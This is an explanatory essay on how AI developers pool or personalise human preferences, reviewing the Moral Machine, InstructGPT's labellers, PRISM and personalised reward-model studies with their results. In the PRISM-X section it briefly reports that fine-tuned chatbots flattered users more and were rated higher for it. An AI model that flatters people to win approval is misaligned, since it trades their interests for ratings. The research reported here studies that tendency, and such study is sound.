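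A defender of voting could reply that any rule for a fleet of cars will go against somebody's preferences, and that engineers choosing the rule would overrule many more people and consult fewer. People who lose an election usually accept the result, even if they think the winners are wrong, because they had a vote and will get another. This argument is strong for votes that people knowingly take part in, but the Moral Machine was not such a vote. Its creators called it a "serious game", its participants were whoever came to the website, and the people whom a car might hit could not object to the result or reverse it. The averaged model might predict visitors' choices well, but nobody authorised it to decide for them.

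Some members of the same team later applied the method at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that distributes donated food among hundreds of organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. They had a better claim to decide than the Moral Machine's voters because they knew what they were voting on and would be affected by the results. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, enough for their models to predict their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

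Proportional influence would also suit food donations better than car crashes. A pantry passed over for one donation can receive the next, so each group of voters can get its share of the decisions over a year. A later decision can't make up for a death in a crash. A proportional rule would also have to decide similar crashes differently, sparing the child in some and the older person in others, to give each group its share.

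Not every preference deserves a share of the decisions. Awad and colleagues found a weaker but clear tendency to spare executives over homeless people. If 20% of voters held this view, a proportional rule would let them decide some of the cases in which it mattered. Homeless people need protection from that preference whether a minority or a majority holds it. A legal ban on using social status could protect them in a way that a better voting rule can't, and the proposal of Noothigattu and colleagues would give such a ban precedence over the vote.

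## Looking for individual people in the data: InstructGPT, PRISM and Community Alignment

The Moral Machine researchers could fit a model to each voter because the website recorded who made each choice. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it pooled the choices of a small group of paid workers and fitted one reward model to them, without using information about which worker made each choice. Other researchers have since published datasets that record who chose what, and have tried to infer individual preferences from them.

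### The labellers behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the workers, about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

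OpenAI selected these people partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the company set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. Someone with unusual tastes was less likely to get the job, so the screening may have removed some minority preferences before anyone pooled the choices. As a check, OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built from, about as often as the first group did. But InstructGPT was a large improvement that most people would notice, so the check is weak evidence about answers that divide people.

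Two of the original labellers picked the same answer 72.6% of the time. If a share p of labellers prefers one of two answers, the chance that two random labellers agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% could therefore mean that every pair of answers split the labellers about 84 to 16, or that they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. But OpenAI collected only one label for most comparisons, so its data rarely show which pairs were controversial.

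The labellers' tastes overlapped a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices of labellers in the held-out group and 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups. The second figure is about the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list several groups besides the labellers who influenced the result. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI picked those customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The paper doesn't claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences, and it says no system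 can suit everyone at once. It suggests giving minority labellers more weight when a text particularly affects their group, or training separate models for separate groups.

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, rather than report their own wishes. The labellers usually didn't know where the answer would appear. They had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same 40 people would probably have produced a different reward model if they had labelled the training data under the evaluation instructions. InstructGPT's reward model therefore represents screened contractors' guesses, made under OpenAI's rules, about what OpenAI's customers wanted.

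### Records of who chose what

Santurkar and co-authors used multiple-choice survey questions to compare language models' opinions with those of the wider public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, cite it as evidence that standard RLHF biases models towards the views of Western, democratic, postgraduate-educated people, although most users live outside the United States. That finding concerns models from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may lean differently. Dong, Hu and colleagues also point out that multiple-choice questions differ from ordinary use. The opinion a model picks from a list doesn't show which of two long answers a user would rather read.

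*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected judgments of actual conversations. It recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the census populations of the UK and the US. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their experience with chatbots and how they wanted chatbots to behave, then talked to chatbots and rated the answers. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on personal reward models, reports that the participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Every rating carries a pseudonymous ID that links it to the participant's survey answers. The project deliberately sought controversial and value-laden topics, where disagreement was expected.

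*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a study of 15,000 people in five countries. Its designers say the way developers usually collect comparisons makes certain preferences impossible to learn, and they wanted to fix this. If the options don't differ in the ways people care about, recording who chose doesn't help. For example, someone who wants short answers can't show it by choosing between two long ones.

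*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* treats the ability to represent different preferences as a step before deciding which ones to act on. It doesn't recommend that chatbots follow every preference found in the data.

### Shared components and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, work out what a developer could gain by knowing who is asking. Let p be the chance that a particular user prefers answer A to answer B. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer can please users at most this often:

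max(average of p, 1 − average of p)

One who knows each user's p can choose for each of them separately, which raises the figure to

average of max(p, 1 − p)

Knowing who is asking helps in only one of the two populations described earlier, although both give a pooled win rate of 75%. It raises the share of satisfied choices to 100% when 75 users always pick A and 25 always pick B, but the share stays at 75% when all 100 users pick A three times out of four. We can therefore tell the populations apart by fitting a model with a separate setting for each person, which predicts choices better than a pooled model only in the first population.

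Few people make enough choices for a reward model of their own. Barreto and colleagues and Bose and colleagues independently proposed much the same solution, in which everyone shares a small set of components and each person has their own weights:

score for person u = w_u1 × f₁(answer) + … + w_uK × f_K(answer)

Each component f scores an answer, and a person's weight on that component is how much they care about it. The voter models of the Moral Machine had the same form, but their 23 features were ones researchers could count, such as the number of children. Here the computer learns the components from everybody's choices, and nobody has to name them. For a new person, the developer keeps the components fixed and fits only that person's K weights, which takes far fewer choices than fitting a whole reward model.

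Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the error of such models. If the number of raters is fixed, this limit never falls to zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. It is therefore best, in theory, to collect 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 different people. One comparison per person helps the model learn the shared components but is too little to learn any one person's preferences, so that person has to supply more comparisons later. The researchers also show that if everyone has the same preferences, personal weights don't help and may make the model need more data.

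Bose and colleagues tested their version, called LoRe, on simulated users, on workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and on PRISM. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each method predicted correctly.

| Data | One pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| 40 workers comparing Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 66.5% |
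| 1,286 PRISM participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result looked especially impressive because LoRe had fewer than four comparisons per person to learn from. But Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. The code presented each preferred answer as ordinary text and each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation, without learning anything about anyone's tastes.

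With this error, accuracy on new comparisons was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected it, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. They write that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error affected the published figures. This is one side's account, and they didn't rerun the Reddit comparison. Still, the 71% for PRISM is no longer good evidence that personal weights work.

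### Separating the shared part from the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues then built their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to measure how much the personal weights contribute. They split each person's weights into two parts:

weights for person u = w̄ + δ_u

The population term w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is how far person u departs from it. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward model for the whole population. If this makes the predictions worse, the personal terms captured real differences between people's preferences.

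Unlike LoRe, the method also allows negative weights. With only one component, such as length, LoRe has to rank answers the same way for everyone. Negative weights let one component describe both people who like long answers and people who dislike them.

They started from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. They left that model unchanged and learned up to 20 components from its numbers, penalising large weights to discourage memorising. They used 200 people from Community Alignment who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English, half of whom had made 225 or more.

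The new method predicted about 67% of choices in parts of conversations that it hadn't trained on, compared with 64% for the starting model. LoRe, trained on the same corrected data, predicted about 61%, although it reproduced 99.5% of its training choices. Setting the new method's personal terms to zero lowered its accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs, so the whole improvement over the starting model came from the population term.

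Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their penalty had suppressed the personal terms, but removing it made no difference. The personal terms also didn't help among the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons each. They also tried adapting the model to 60 people it had never seen. For this group, the starting model was 63.8% accurate, and the population term alone reached 66.6%.

| Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy after adding a personal term | Change from the population term alone, in points |
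|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 |

With only a few comparisons, the personal term fitted noise and made predictions slightly worse. On PRISM, too, a person's own fitted preferences predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen participant's fitted preferences did.

A method that can't detect personal differences would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested theirs on 60 invented people with distinct tastes, who often chose differently when shown the same pair of answers. Preferences fitted to one person predicted that person's choices 40 percentage points more accurately than preferences fitted to someone else. In one run, a single model for everyone scored 52%, and the personal models scored 91%.

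They then added an artificial disagreement to PRISM by dividing the participants into two groups and altering the numbers describing the answers so that the groups had opposite preferences along one chosen direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, while a single direction for everyone scored 57%. PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person for the method to find at least one kind of disagreement.

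### Whom the population term describes

If the personal terms add nothing, the invented person behind the scores represents individuals better than the opening example suggested. In that example, the model's 60% forecast was far off for every user, and knowing a user's group would have corrected it. In Community Alignment, the population term predicted strangers' choices as well as any personal model that Eldagla and colleagues could fit.

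The invented person is also fairly stable within that dataset. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 participants in half and fitted the method to each half separately. The population term from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own term. The two terms' scores for the same comparisons correlated at 0.92.

But the population term depends on the dataset it is fitted to. The term fitted to PRISM predicted choices in Community Alignment with 59.8% accuracy, below the starting model's 63.6%, while the term fitted to Community Alignment scored 70.5% in the same test. So "the population's preferences" in one of these datasets don't describe people in general. The datasets differ in their participants, their prompts and the answers on offer, and the result doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

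The population term is also hard to describe in words. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with eleven named qualities and found slight matches with several, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency. To measure each quality, they had a language model write contrasting examples of it. When they repeated this for six qualities with a second language model, the two measures of "repetition" had a cosine similarity of −0.25, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. A description of a typical user based on such matches would therefore partly reflect the model that wrote the examples.

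### Why the personal terms might add nothing

The simplest explanation is that people mostly agree about these comparisons. Almost everyone prefers an answer that follows the instructions to one that ignores them, and InstructGPT's labellers showed how far people share such preferences. PRISM's topics were controversial, but two answers to a controversial question can be equally cautious and differ mainly in clarity.

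Agreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because the population term still gets about a third of choices wrong. Some of these errors may come from people who would choose differently if asked again, which no personal model can predict. Others may reflect tastes that everyone shares but the starting model's numbers don't capture. Showing people the same pair twice would help estimate how much a personal model could learn, because there is little to learn from someone who often reverses their own choice.

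Another possibility is that each person made too few choices. This is plausible for PRISM, which Dong, Hu and colleagues consider too small to model individual annotators. It is less plausible for Community Alignment, where even the people with hundreds of comparisons gained nothing, although there were only 37 of them.

The planted disagreement in PRISM doesn't rule out this explanation, because that disagreement was unusually easy to learn. All the participants disagreed along the same direction, so the method could combine everyone's choices to find that direction and then only had to learn which side each person was on. Real people may differ in many separate ways, each shared by only a few others.

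The planted disagreement was also very strong. In the weaker of the two versions that Eldagla and colleagues report, its size was half the typical distance between two answers. If the natural differences between answers were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, the typical difference along any one direction would be 1/64 of that distance, and the planted one would be about 32 times as large. The method may therefore miss real but much weaker tastes, as they acknowledge.

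Personal differences may also exist in a form that the method can't represent. The method uses numbers from a reward model that other researchers had trained without distinguishing between people. That training doesn't favor keeping information about qualities that some people like as much as others dislike, because those preferences cancel out in pooled data.

An experiment by Barreto and colleagues supports this explanation. They invented raters who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. When they learned the shared components using the raters' identities, ten comparisons from a new rater were enough to predict about 70% of that rater's choices. When they fitted personal weights to a reward model trained on pooled choices, the result was no better than with no personal weights.

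The planted differences couldn't reveal this problem because Eldagla and colleagues defined their invented people's tastes using the starting model's numbers, which therefore necessarily contained everything the method needed. A stronger test would be to retrain the starting model on Community Alignment with each person's identity attached.

### Studies that found gains from personal models

Dong, Hu and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and found large gains on two of them. In P-SOUPS, a language model generated answers for invented users with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Personal-LLM used eight existing reward models in place of users. The third dataset contained five real annotators' choices between Reddit summaries.

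| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% differ from the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated | 100% | 98% |
| Personal-LLM | Simulated | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 49% | 27% |

The choice of method mattered most where users disagreed most, and accuracy there differed between methods by up to 36%. Training a separate reward model for each user worked well, and a method that also learned from the other users did up to 6% better. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods performed about as well as a single pooled model.

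Dong, Hu and colleagues explain this by the "room for personalization", the gap between how well a pooled model predicts people and how consistently those people choose. Each Reddit annotator agreed with the majority's choice between 81% and 87% of the time. They estimate that people probably choose consistently no more than 90% of the time, so a perfect personal model could beat a perfect model of the majority by only three to nine points. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, which left more room for personalization than real people would.

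Barreto and colleagues also used reward models as stand-ins for users, and their personal weights matched or beat a single model in most cases. But they first limited the data to comparisons on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority. The experiment therefore shows that personal weights help when people disagree, but it doesn't measure how often people disagree.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started from real users' questions and lists of what each user wanted from an answer. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote one answer that followed each list and another that avoided it, making 2,830 pairs. On questions about lifestyle, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model picked the answer that followed the list 57.5% of the time, while two personalised models did so 66.5% and 67.3% of the time. On questions about art and entertainment, both personalised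 models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The users never chose between the answers, so the test measures how well a model can match answers to a written list of wants.

The highest scores in that test, up to 75.9%, came from Gemini-3-Flash, which received no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute such results to an overlap between what individuals want and what people want in general. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

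Averages can hide the people for whom a personal model matters most. One of the eight simulated users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, but Dong, Hu and colleagues found that a separate reward model preserved them. The method with the best average accuracy preserved them only partly. Likewise, a personal term that changes the average across 200 people by only 0.07 points could still be useful to two or three of them.

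Fitting a reward model to individual preferences can also make it worse at safety and reasoning. Dong, Hu and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on tests of both and trained it further on single users' choices. Its scores fell by up to 20% when it was trained on the simulated users' choices, but hardly changed with those of the Reddit annotators, who mostly agreed with each other.

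## Written profiles of single users

The personal weights in the methods above are lists of numbers, which the people they describe can't easily interpret. A developer can instead ask a language model to write a user profile, a short description of the person that the person can read and other language models can use.

Suppose a user compares pairs of answers about a rash, a pension, a recipe and the offside rule, and picks the shorter answer each time. From these choices, a language model writes a profile describing the user as someone who values brevity, works long hours and distrusts experts. To test the profile, researchers set aside some of the user's other choices. They give a second model the profile and a new pair of answers, and ask it to predict which answer the user picked. If the second model predicts better with the profile than without it, the profile contains some useful information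 about the user's tastes.

This profile would probably pass because of the remark about brevity. The test wouldn't show that the language model had made up the long hours and the distrust of experts.

### How much of a person's ratings survives

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had language models write "value profiles", which are bulleted lists of the values that might explain a person's ratings. They wanted to know how much a profile loses compared with the ratings it summarises, and whether it is more useful than the person's demographics. For each kind of information, they trained a small language model to predict ratings by half of the people in a dataset, then tested it on the other half. They measured useful information as

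(average of −ln p without the information) − (average of −ln p with it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual answer.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings on all four large datasets, which covered survey opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. The profiles also carried more useful information than demographics on four of the five datasets that included demographic data. But the raters in the moral-judgement data were named values, rights and duties, so only three of the large datasets contain ratings by people. The researchers also tested chatbot choices from PRISM, but had too few for a confident comparison.

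The ratings contained limited information. In the survey data, a model given no information about the respondent assigned the actual answer a geometric mean probability of about 37%. Giving the model the person's other answers raised this to about 44%, and giving it a profile instead raised it to about 42%. Demographics did slightly better than profiles here because they included politics. Ideology alone raised the share of correct predictions from 52.0% to 59.2%.

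A profile could in principle pass the test by becoming a private code between the two models. Sorensen and colleagues guarded against this by training only the model that makes the predictions, so the profiles stayed in ordinary English. They also had Gemini match two profiles to two sets of predictions. For a question about refusing a vaccine, for example, one profile was about individual liberty and the other about the collective good. Its matches were correct 80% of the time on PRISM and about 90% or more on the other datasets.

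Some of the information in a profile describes a type of person more than an individual. On the survey and toxicity data, assigning everyone to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as giving each person their own. Profiles may also leave out how people phrase things. In a dataset of British opinions, participants' earlier explanations of their answers helped a model predict the wording of new ones, but profiles didn't. This result is tentative because the dataset was the smallest, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that some people began every explanation with the same phrase, which a list of values wouldn't include.

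### Guessing why someone chose

A choice between two chatbot answers is harder to summarise than a survey response, because the answers differ in many ways at once. Someone who picks a short, polite answer over a long, blunt one may care about the length, the tone or neither. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) deal with this by having a language model guess a reason for each choice and then checking its guesses.

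The model first sees a pair of answers without knowing which one the user picked. It explains which answer the user might prefer and predicts the user's choice. If the prediction is wrong, the method discards the explanation. The method repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the batch of explanations that best predicts some further choices. The model then turns this batch into a written persona, and the method selects a few of the user's past choices to show with it as examples.

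These checks are weak when a person has made few choices. When there are only two answers, a wrong explanation still leads to the right prediction half the time. The median Arena user in the experiment had made seven comparisons, and the method set aside a fifth of them, only one or two, for choosing the best batch.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. To make the test hard, they left out pairs on which five language models all matched the user's choice or all differed from it. The table gives the share of choices that two language models predicted correctly, one with about 8 billion parameters (8B) and one with about 70 billion (70B).

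| What the model had to go on | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 57.4% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Example choices | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and example choices | 57.9% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Training on pooled choices, nothing about the user | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

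With the larger model, the example choices account for the whole improvement, and using the persona alone was slightly worse than using no profile. The persona seemed to help the smaller model on Arena, particularly when the persona was written using instructions developed with the larger model, which raised the smaller model's score to 59.2%. The Arena figures have margins of error of four points or more, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

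An ordinary reward model fitted to pooled choices was more accurate than every prompt that described the user. Adding personas and examples to its training changed its accuracy by less than two points in either direction. As with the personal weights that Eldagla and colleagues fitted, information about what people in general prefer on these websites helped predict choices far more than information about the individual user.

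### Training the writer

A language model may also write a poor profile because it doesn't know which details will matter. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train it to find out. Their method is called PLUS. A summariser writes a text z about the user, and a reward model uses the text to score two answers. If the user picked A over B, the summariser earns

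ln σ(s(A | z) − s(B | z))

where σ is the logistic function and s(A | z) is the score of A given the summary. This reward is near zero when the reward model confidently predicts the right answer, and strongly negative when it is confidently wrong. The summariser learns to write texts that earn more, the reward model then learns from the new texts, and the two keep taking turns.

One test used invented users who wanted to talk about either cats or dogs. Before training, the summariser described one user as preferring short, factual information. After training, it described the same user as interested in cat behaviour and not in dogs. Two harder tests used invented users who cared about different qualities in an answer, such as helpfulness or honesty.

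| Share of choices predicted | Cats or dogs | Two qualities | Four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Summaries without training | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true preferences, in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

In the test with two qualities, summaries from the trained model were as useful as statements of the users' true preferences. Summaries from GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, led to only 59.3% accuracy, even with a larger reward model. So a model that hasn't been trained to write these summaries can miss a preference that would fit in one sentence.

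The gain was much smaller with real people. Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested it on conversations left out of training. It predicted these participants' choices correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a pooled model, but did poorly on people who weren't in the training data.

They nevertheless gave GPT-4o summaries of 308 such people and asked it to answer new prompts for them. The personalised answers beat its usual ones 72% of the time, but the participants never saw the answers. Another reward model judged them, which they had trained to take account of what participants said in a survey that they wanted.

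### What returning participants preferred

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the original study's participants directly. In September 2025, almost two years after that study, they brought back 530 people from 52 countries. Each person talked to four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once on any subject they liked and once each on their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.

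The generic chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A pooled version was trained further on everyone's PRISM choices, using DPO. A personal version was trained similarly but also learned ten vectors for each participant, which no human could read. The fourth chatbot was a Llama model with no further training, but its instructions included a written description of the participant. For some participants, this description was based only on demographics such as age, gender and employment. For others, it also included a profile that GPT-4o wrote from their conversations, choices and what they had said they wanted.

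| Chatbot | Favourite after one answer | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic | Length of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 characters |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | | | 306 characters |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 characters |

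The last row, where describing the user seems to have made the chatbot worse, combines two quite different descriptions. Chatbots that had only demographics got an average rating of 52, and those that also had a written profile got 59, about the same as the generic chatbot. Demographics therefore seem to have lowered the ratings, and the written profile seems to have roughly made up for it. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal, but this seven-point gap is larger than the whole benefit of personal training.

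Length also affected the results, with every extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplying its odds of being the favourite by about 1.6. After the researchers adjusted for length, the written descriptions no longer had a clear disadvantage in people's choices and rankings, and the advantage of pooled training shrank considerably. The personally trained chatbot still beat the generic one. Its lead over the pooled one was small throughout, at 1.5 points in the ratings, and the final rankings showed no reliable difference between the two.

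When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences, so the profiles weren't simply out of date. The choice of model may have mattered more. Kirk and colleagues expect written descriptions to work better with models stronger than the Llama models they used. They also didn't try to optimise the instructions.

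Participants' preferences may also have been a poor guide to their interests. A language model scored the fine-tuned chatbots about half a point higher on a ten-point scale for both flattery and acting like a friend. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The study didn't follow participants to see whether these behaviors were good for them.

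### Asking a language model to play the user

If a description captured a person fully, a language model should be able to read it and choose as the person would. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographics and the two texts they had written about their values and how a chatbot should behave.

When GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had just had, it picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations with the chatbots, agreement fell to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People weren't perfectly consistent either, but their top-rated chatbot was also their top-ranked one 68.8% of the time.

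On average, the simulated users nevertheless ranked the four chatbots almost as the participants did. One version matched the order exactly, and the other swapped only the personal and pooled chatbots. A developer who checked only these averages could conclude that the simulation worked, although it usually got the individual's favourite wrong.

Some of GPT-4o's mistakes had nothing to do with the person. In its own conversations, it ranked the chatbot shown first as best 44.9% of the time and the one shown last as best 7.2% of the time. Real participants ranked the chatbot in each position as best between 23% and 29% of the time.

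The simulated users also tended to choose general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. The simulated users were much more like one another than the participants were, especially when they discussed their emotional wellbeing. They were also more polite and polished, and often repeated facts from their own descriptions.

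These differences affected the chatbots' behaviour. When a real person became more flattering, the chatbot tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but when a simulated user did the same, it tended to become less flattering. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated users could therefore miss a problem that builds up over a real conversation. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Kirk and colleagues mention newer methods that train simulators on real behaviour, so these results don't show the best that a simulation can do.

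### Habitual viewers and explorers

A simple profile can also be numerical. A streaming service can represent each film or programme as a vector based on its title and description, and each viewer as the average of the vectors for everything they have watched. Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, compared such averages with written summaries for 10,000 users of a real service. They turned the summaries into vectors too, so that the same kind of scoring model could rank about 240,000 titles for each viewer.

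Viewers counted as "explorers" if none of the titles they watched later appeared in their earlier history, which was true of 1,761 people. The others had returned to at least one title. The service didn't allow absolute figures, so the table shows how the written summary compared with the average.

| | Habitual viewers | Explorers |
|---|---|---|
| Later viewing found in the top 10 | −31.7% | +18.7% |
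| Later viewing found in the top 100 | −10.2% | +9.5% |
| Number of different titles in everyone's top 10 | −78.3% | −74.0% |

The gain for explorers in the top 10 could be due to chance, but the gain in the top 100 is statistically significant. Both results make sense if summaries replace specific titles with general themes. If someone watches the same baking contest every week, an average of their past viewing stays close to that programme, while a summary such as "enjoys gentle competitions" could describe hundreds of others. The general description is more useful for someone who is about to try something new.

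The service can't sort viewers this way in advance, because the labels depend on what each viewer watches later. Explorers tended to have shorter and more varied histories, but Sabouri and colleagues didn't build a method to predict which viewers would be explorers. They also tested the profiles only on past records, where the new recommendations couldn't change what anyone watched.

The last row of the table matters for explorers too. Although each viewer had their own summary, the summaries led to far fewer different titles across all viewers, and these titles were more popular. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that language models have learned more about popular titles, which biases the summaries towards them. Another possible cause is that summaries written under the same instructions use similar phrases, which gives different viewers similar vectors. Either way, some of the differences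 between viewers disappeared before anyone pooled their profiles.

### Details that no choice supports

Summaries can add guesses about a user as well as leave out information. Sorensen and colleagues told their profile writer that "it is okay to be speculative as long as you are exhaustive". This makes sense if the goal is prediction, since a useless guess need not affect the model's output. But they acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that the writer may pick one arbitrarily. A person reading the profile could not tell which lines came from clear evidence.

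Many statements in a profile also fit almost anyone. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each persona with what a PRISM participant had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the larger Llama model, GPT-4o-mini found a strong match 56.1% of the time when the persona belonged to that participant. When personas were paired with random participants, the rate was still 46% to 47%. Among the personas for Arena users, the most common themes included analytical depth, clear structure and curiosity, which many people would say describe them.

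A stereotype can pass the prediction test even though it is wrong about many people. If 60% of retired people in a dataset prefer formal answers, a writer that describes every retired person as formal will be right more often than a coin toss. The profiles improve predictions on average, but they misdescribe the other 40%. Demographics were useful in the American opinion survey, but in the toxicity data the groups that Sorensen and colleagues found each mixed people of different ages, genders, races and education levels, so a writer that guessed someone's view of toxic language from those traits would mostly have been making it up.

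The best check is to show people their own profiles, because they can correct a sentence much more easily than a list of weights. They may well want to make changes. In *PRISM-X*, 47% of participants edited their own 2023 description of how a chatbot should behave, even though nearly all of them still agreed with it. On average, participants rated their comfort at 74 out of 100 for methods that rely on ratings and preferences they had deliberately provided, and 53 for methods that infer things about them. Inferring their psychological characteristics was among the least acceptable. A value profile combines both approaches, because it uses ratings people chose to give to infer values they never stated.

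## A written profile of the typical user

A typical-user profile is a single text that summarises the preferences of a whole population. People who are shown a profile of themselves can correct it, but that safeguard doesn't work here, because a user whom the text doesn't fit can't tell whether the text is wrong or they are unusual.

### From many choices to one paragraph

The simplest way to profile the typical user is to give a language model a sample of the pooled choices and ask it what the typical user wants. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a more careful method. It produces a short list of principles, called a constitution, that is meant to let a language model with only this list reconstruct as many of the original choices as possible.

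A language model first reads one comparison at a time, along with the answer the person picked, and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A clustering program then groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. Next, the language model applies every remaining rule to every comparison and records whether the rule favours the first answer, the second or neither. The method discards rules that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons and those that are wrong more often than right. It ranks the others by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few. One more request to the language model would turn this list into a paragraph beginning "The typical user prefers".

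A developer can also start from a fitted preference model, whose weights may be thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, name a few directions in these weights. A language model reads pairs of options, lists reasons for choosing each one, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 traits. For wine, one trait is how floral the aroma is. The language model then judges which wine is more floral in each of many pairs, and a regression finds the direction that best matches those judgments. A program can then express a person's fitted weight on that trait as a phrase, from "prefer to skip" to "love". Wojtowicz and colleagues do this for one person at a time, but a developer could apply the same steps to a pooled model.

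The main advantage of a written profile is that anyone can read it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* and similar methods give designers a sentence they can act on. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), language models described the kind of learner who would choose or reject various memory aids. The most distinctive words in these descriptions showed that learners mostly preferred step-by-step aids to story-like or romantic ones. This could help teachers write study aids that suit most of a class.

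A readable summary can also reveal habits that developers would rather not teach a chatbot. Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to test a set of suspicious rules on about 13,000 comparisons, most of them from Arena and PRISM.

| Rule: pick the answer that … | Arena: comparisons where it applies | Arena: choices it gets right | PRISM: comparisons where it applies | PRISM: choices it gets right |
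|---|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 97.1% | 57.1% | 96.9% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 45.5% | 62.3% | 17.7% | 71.6% |
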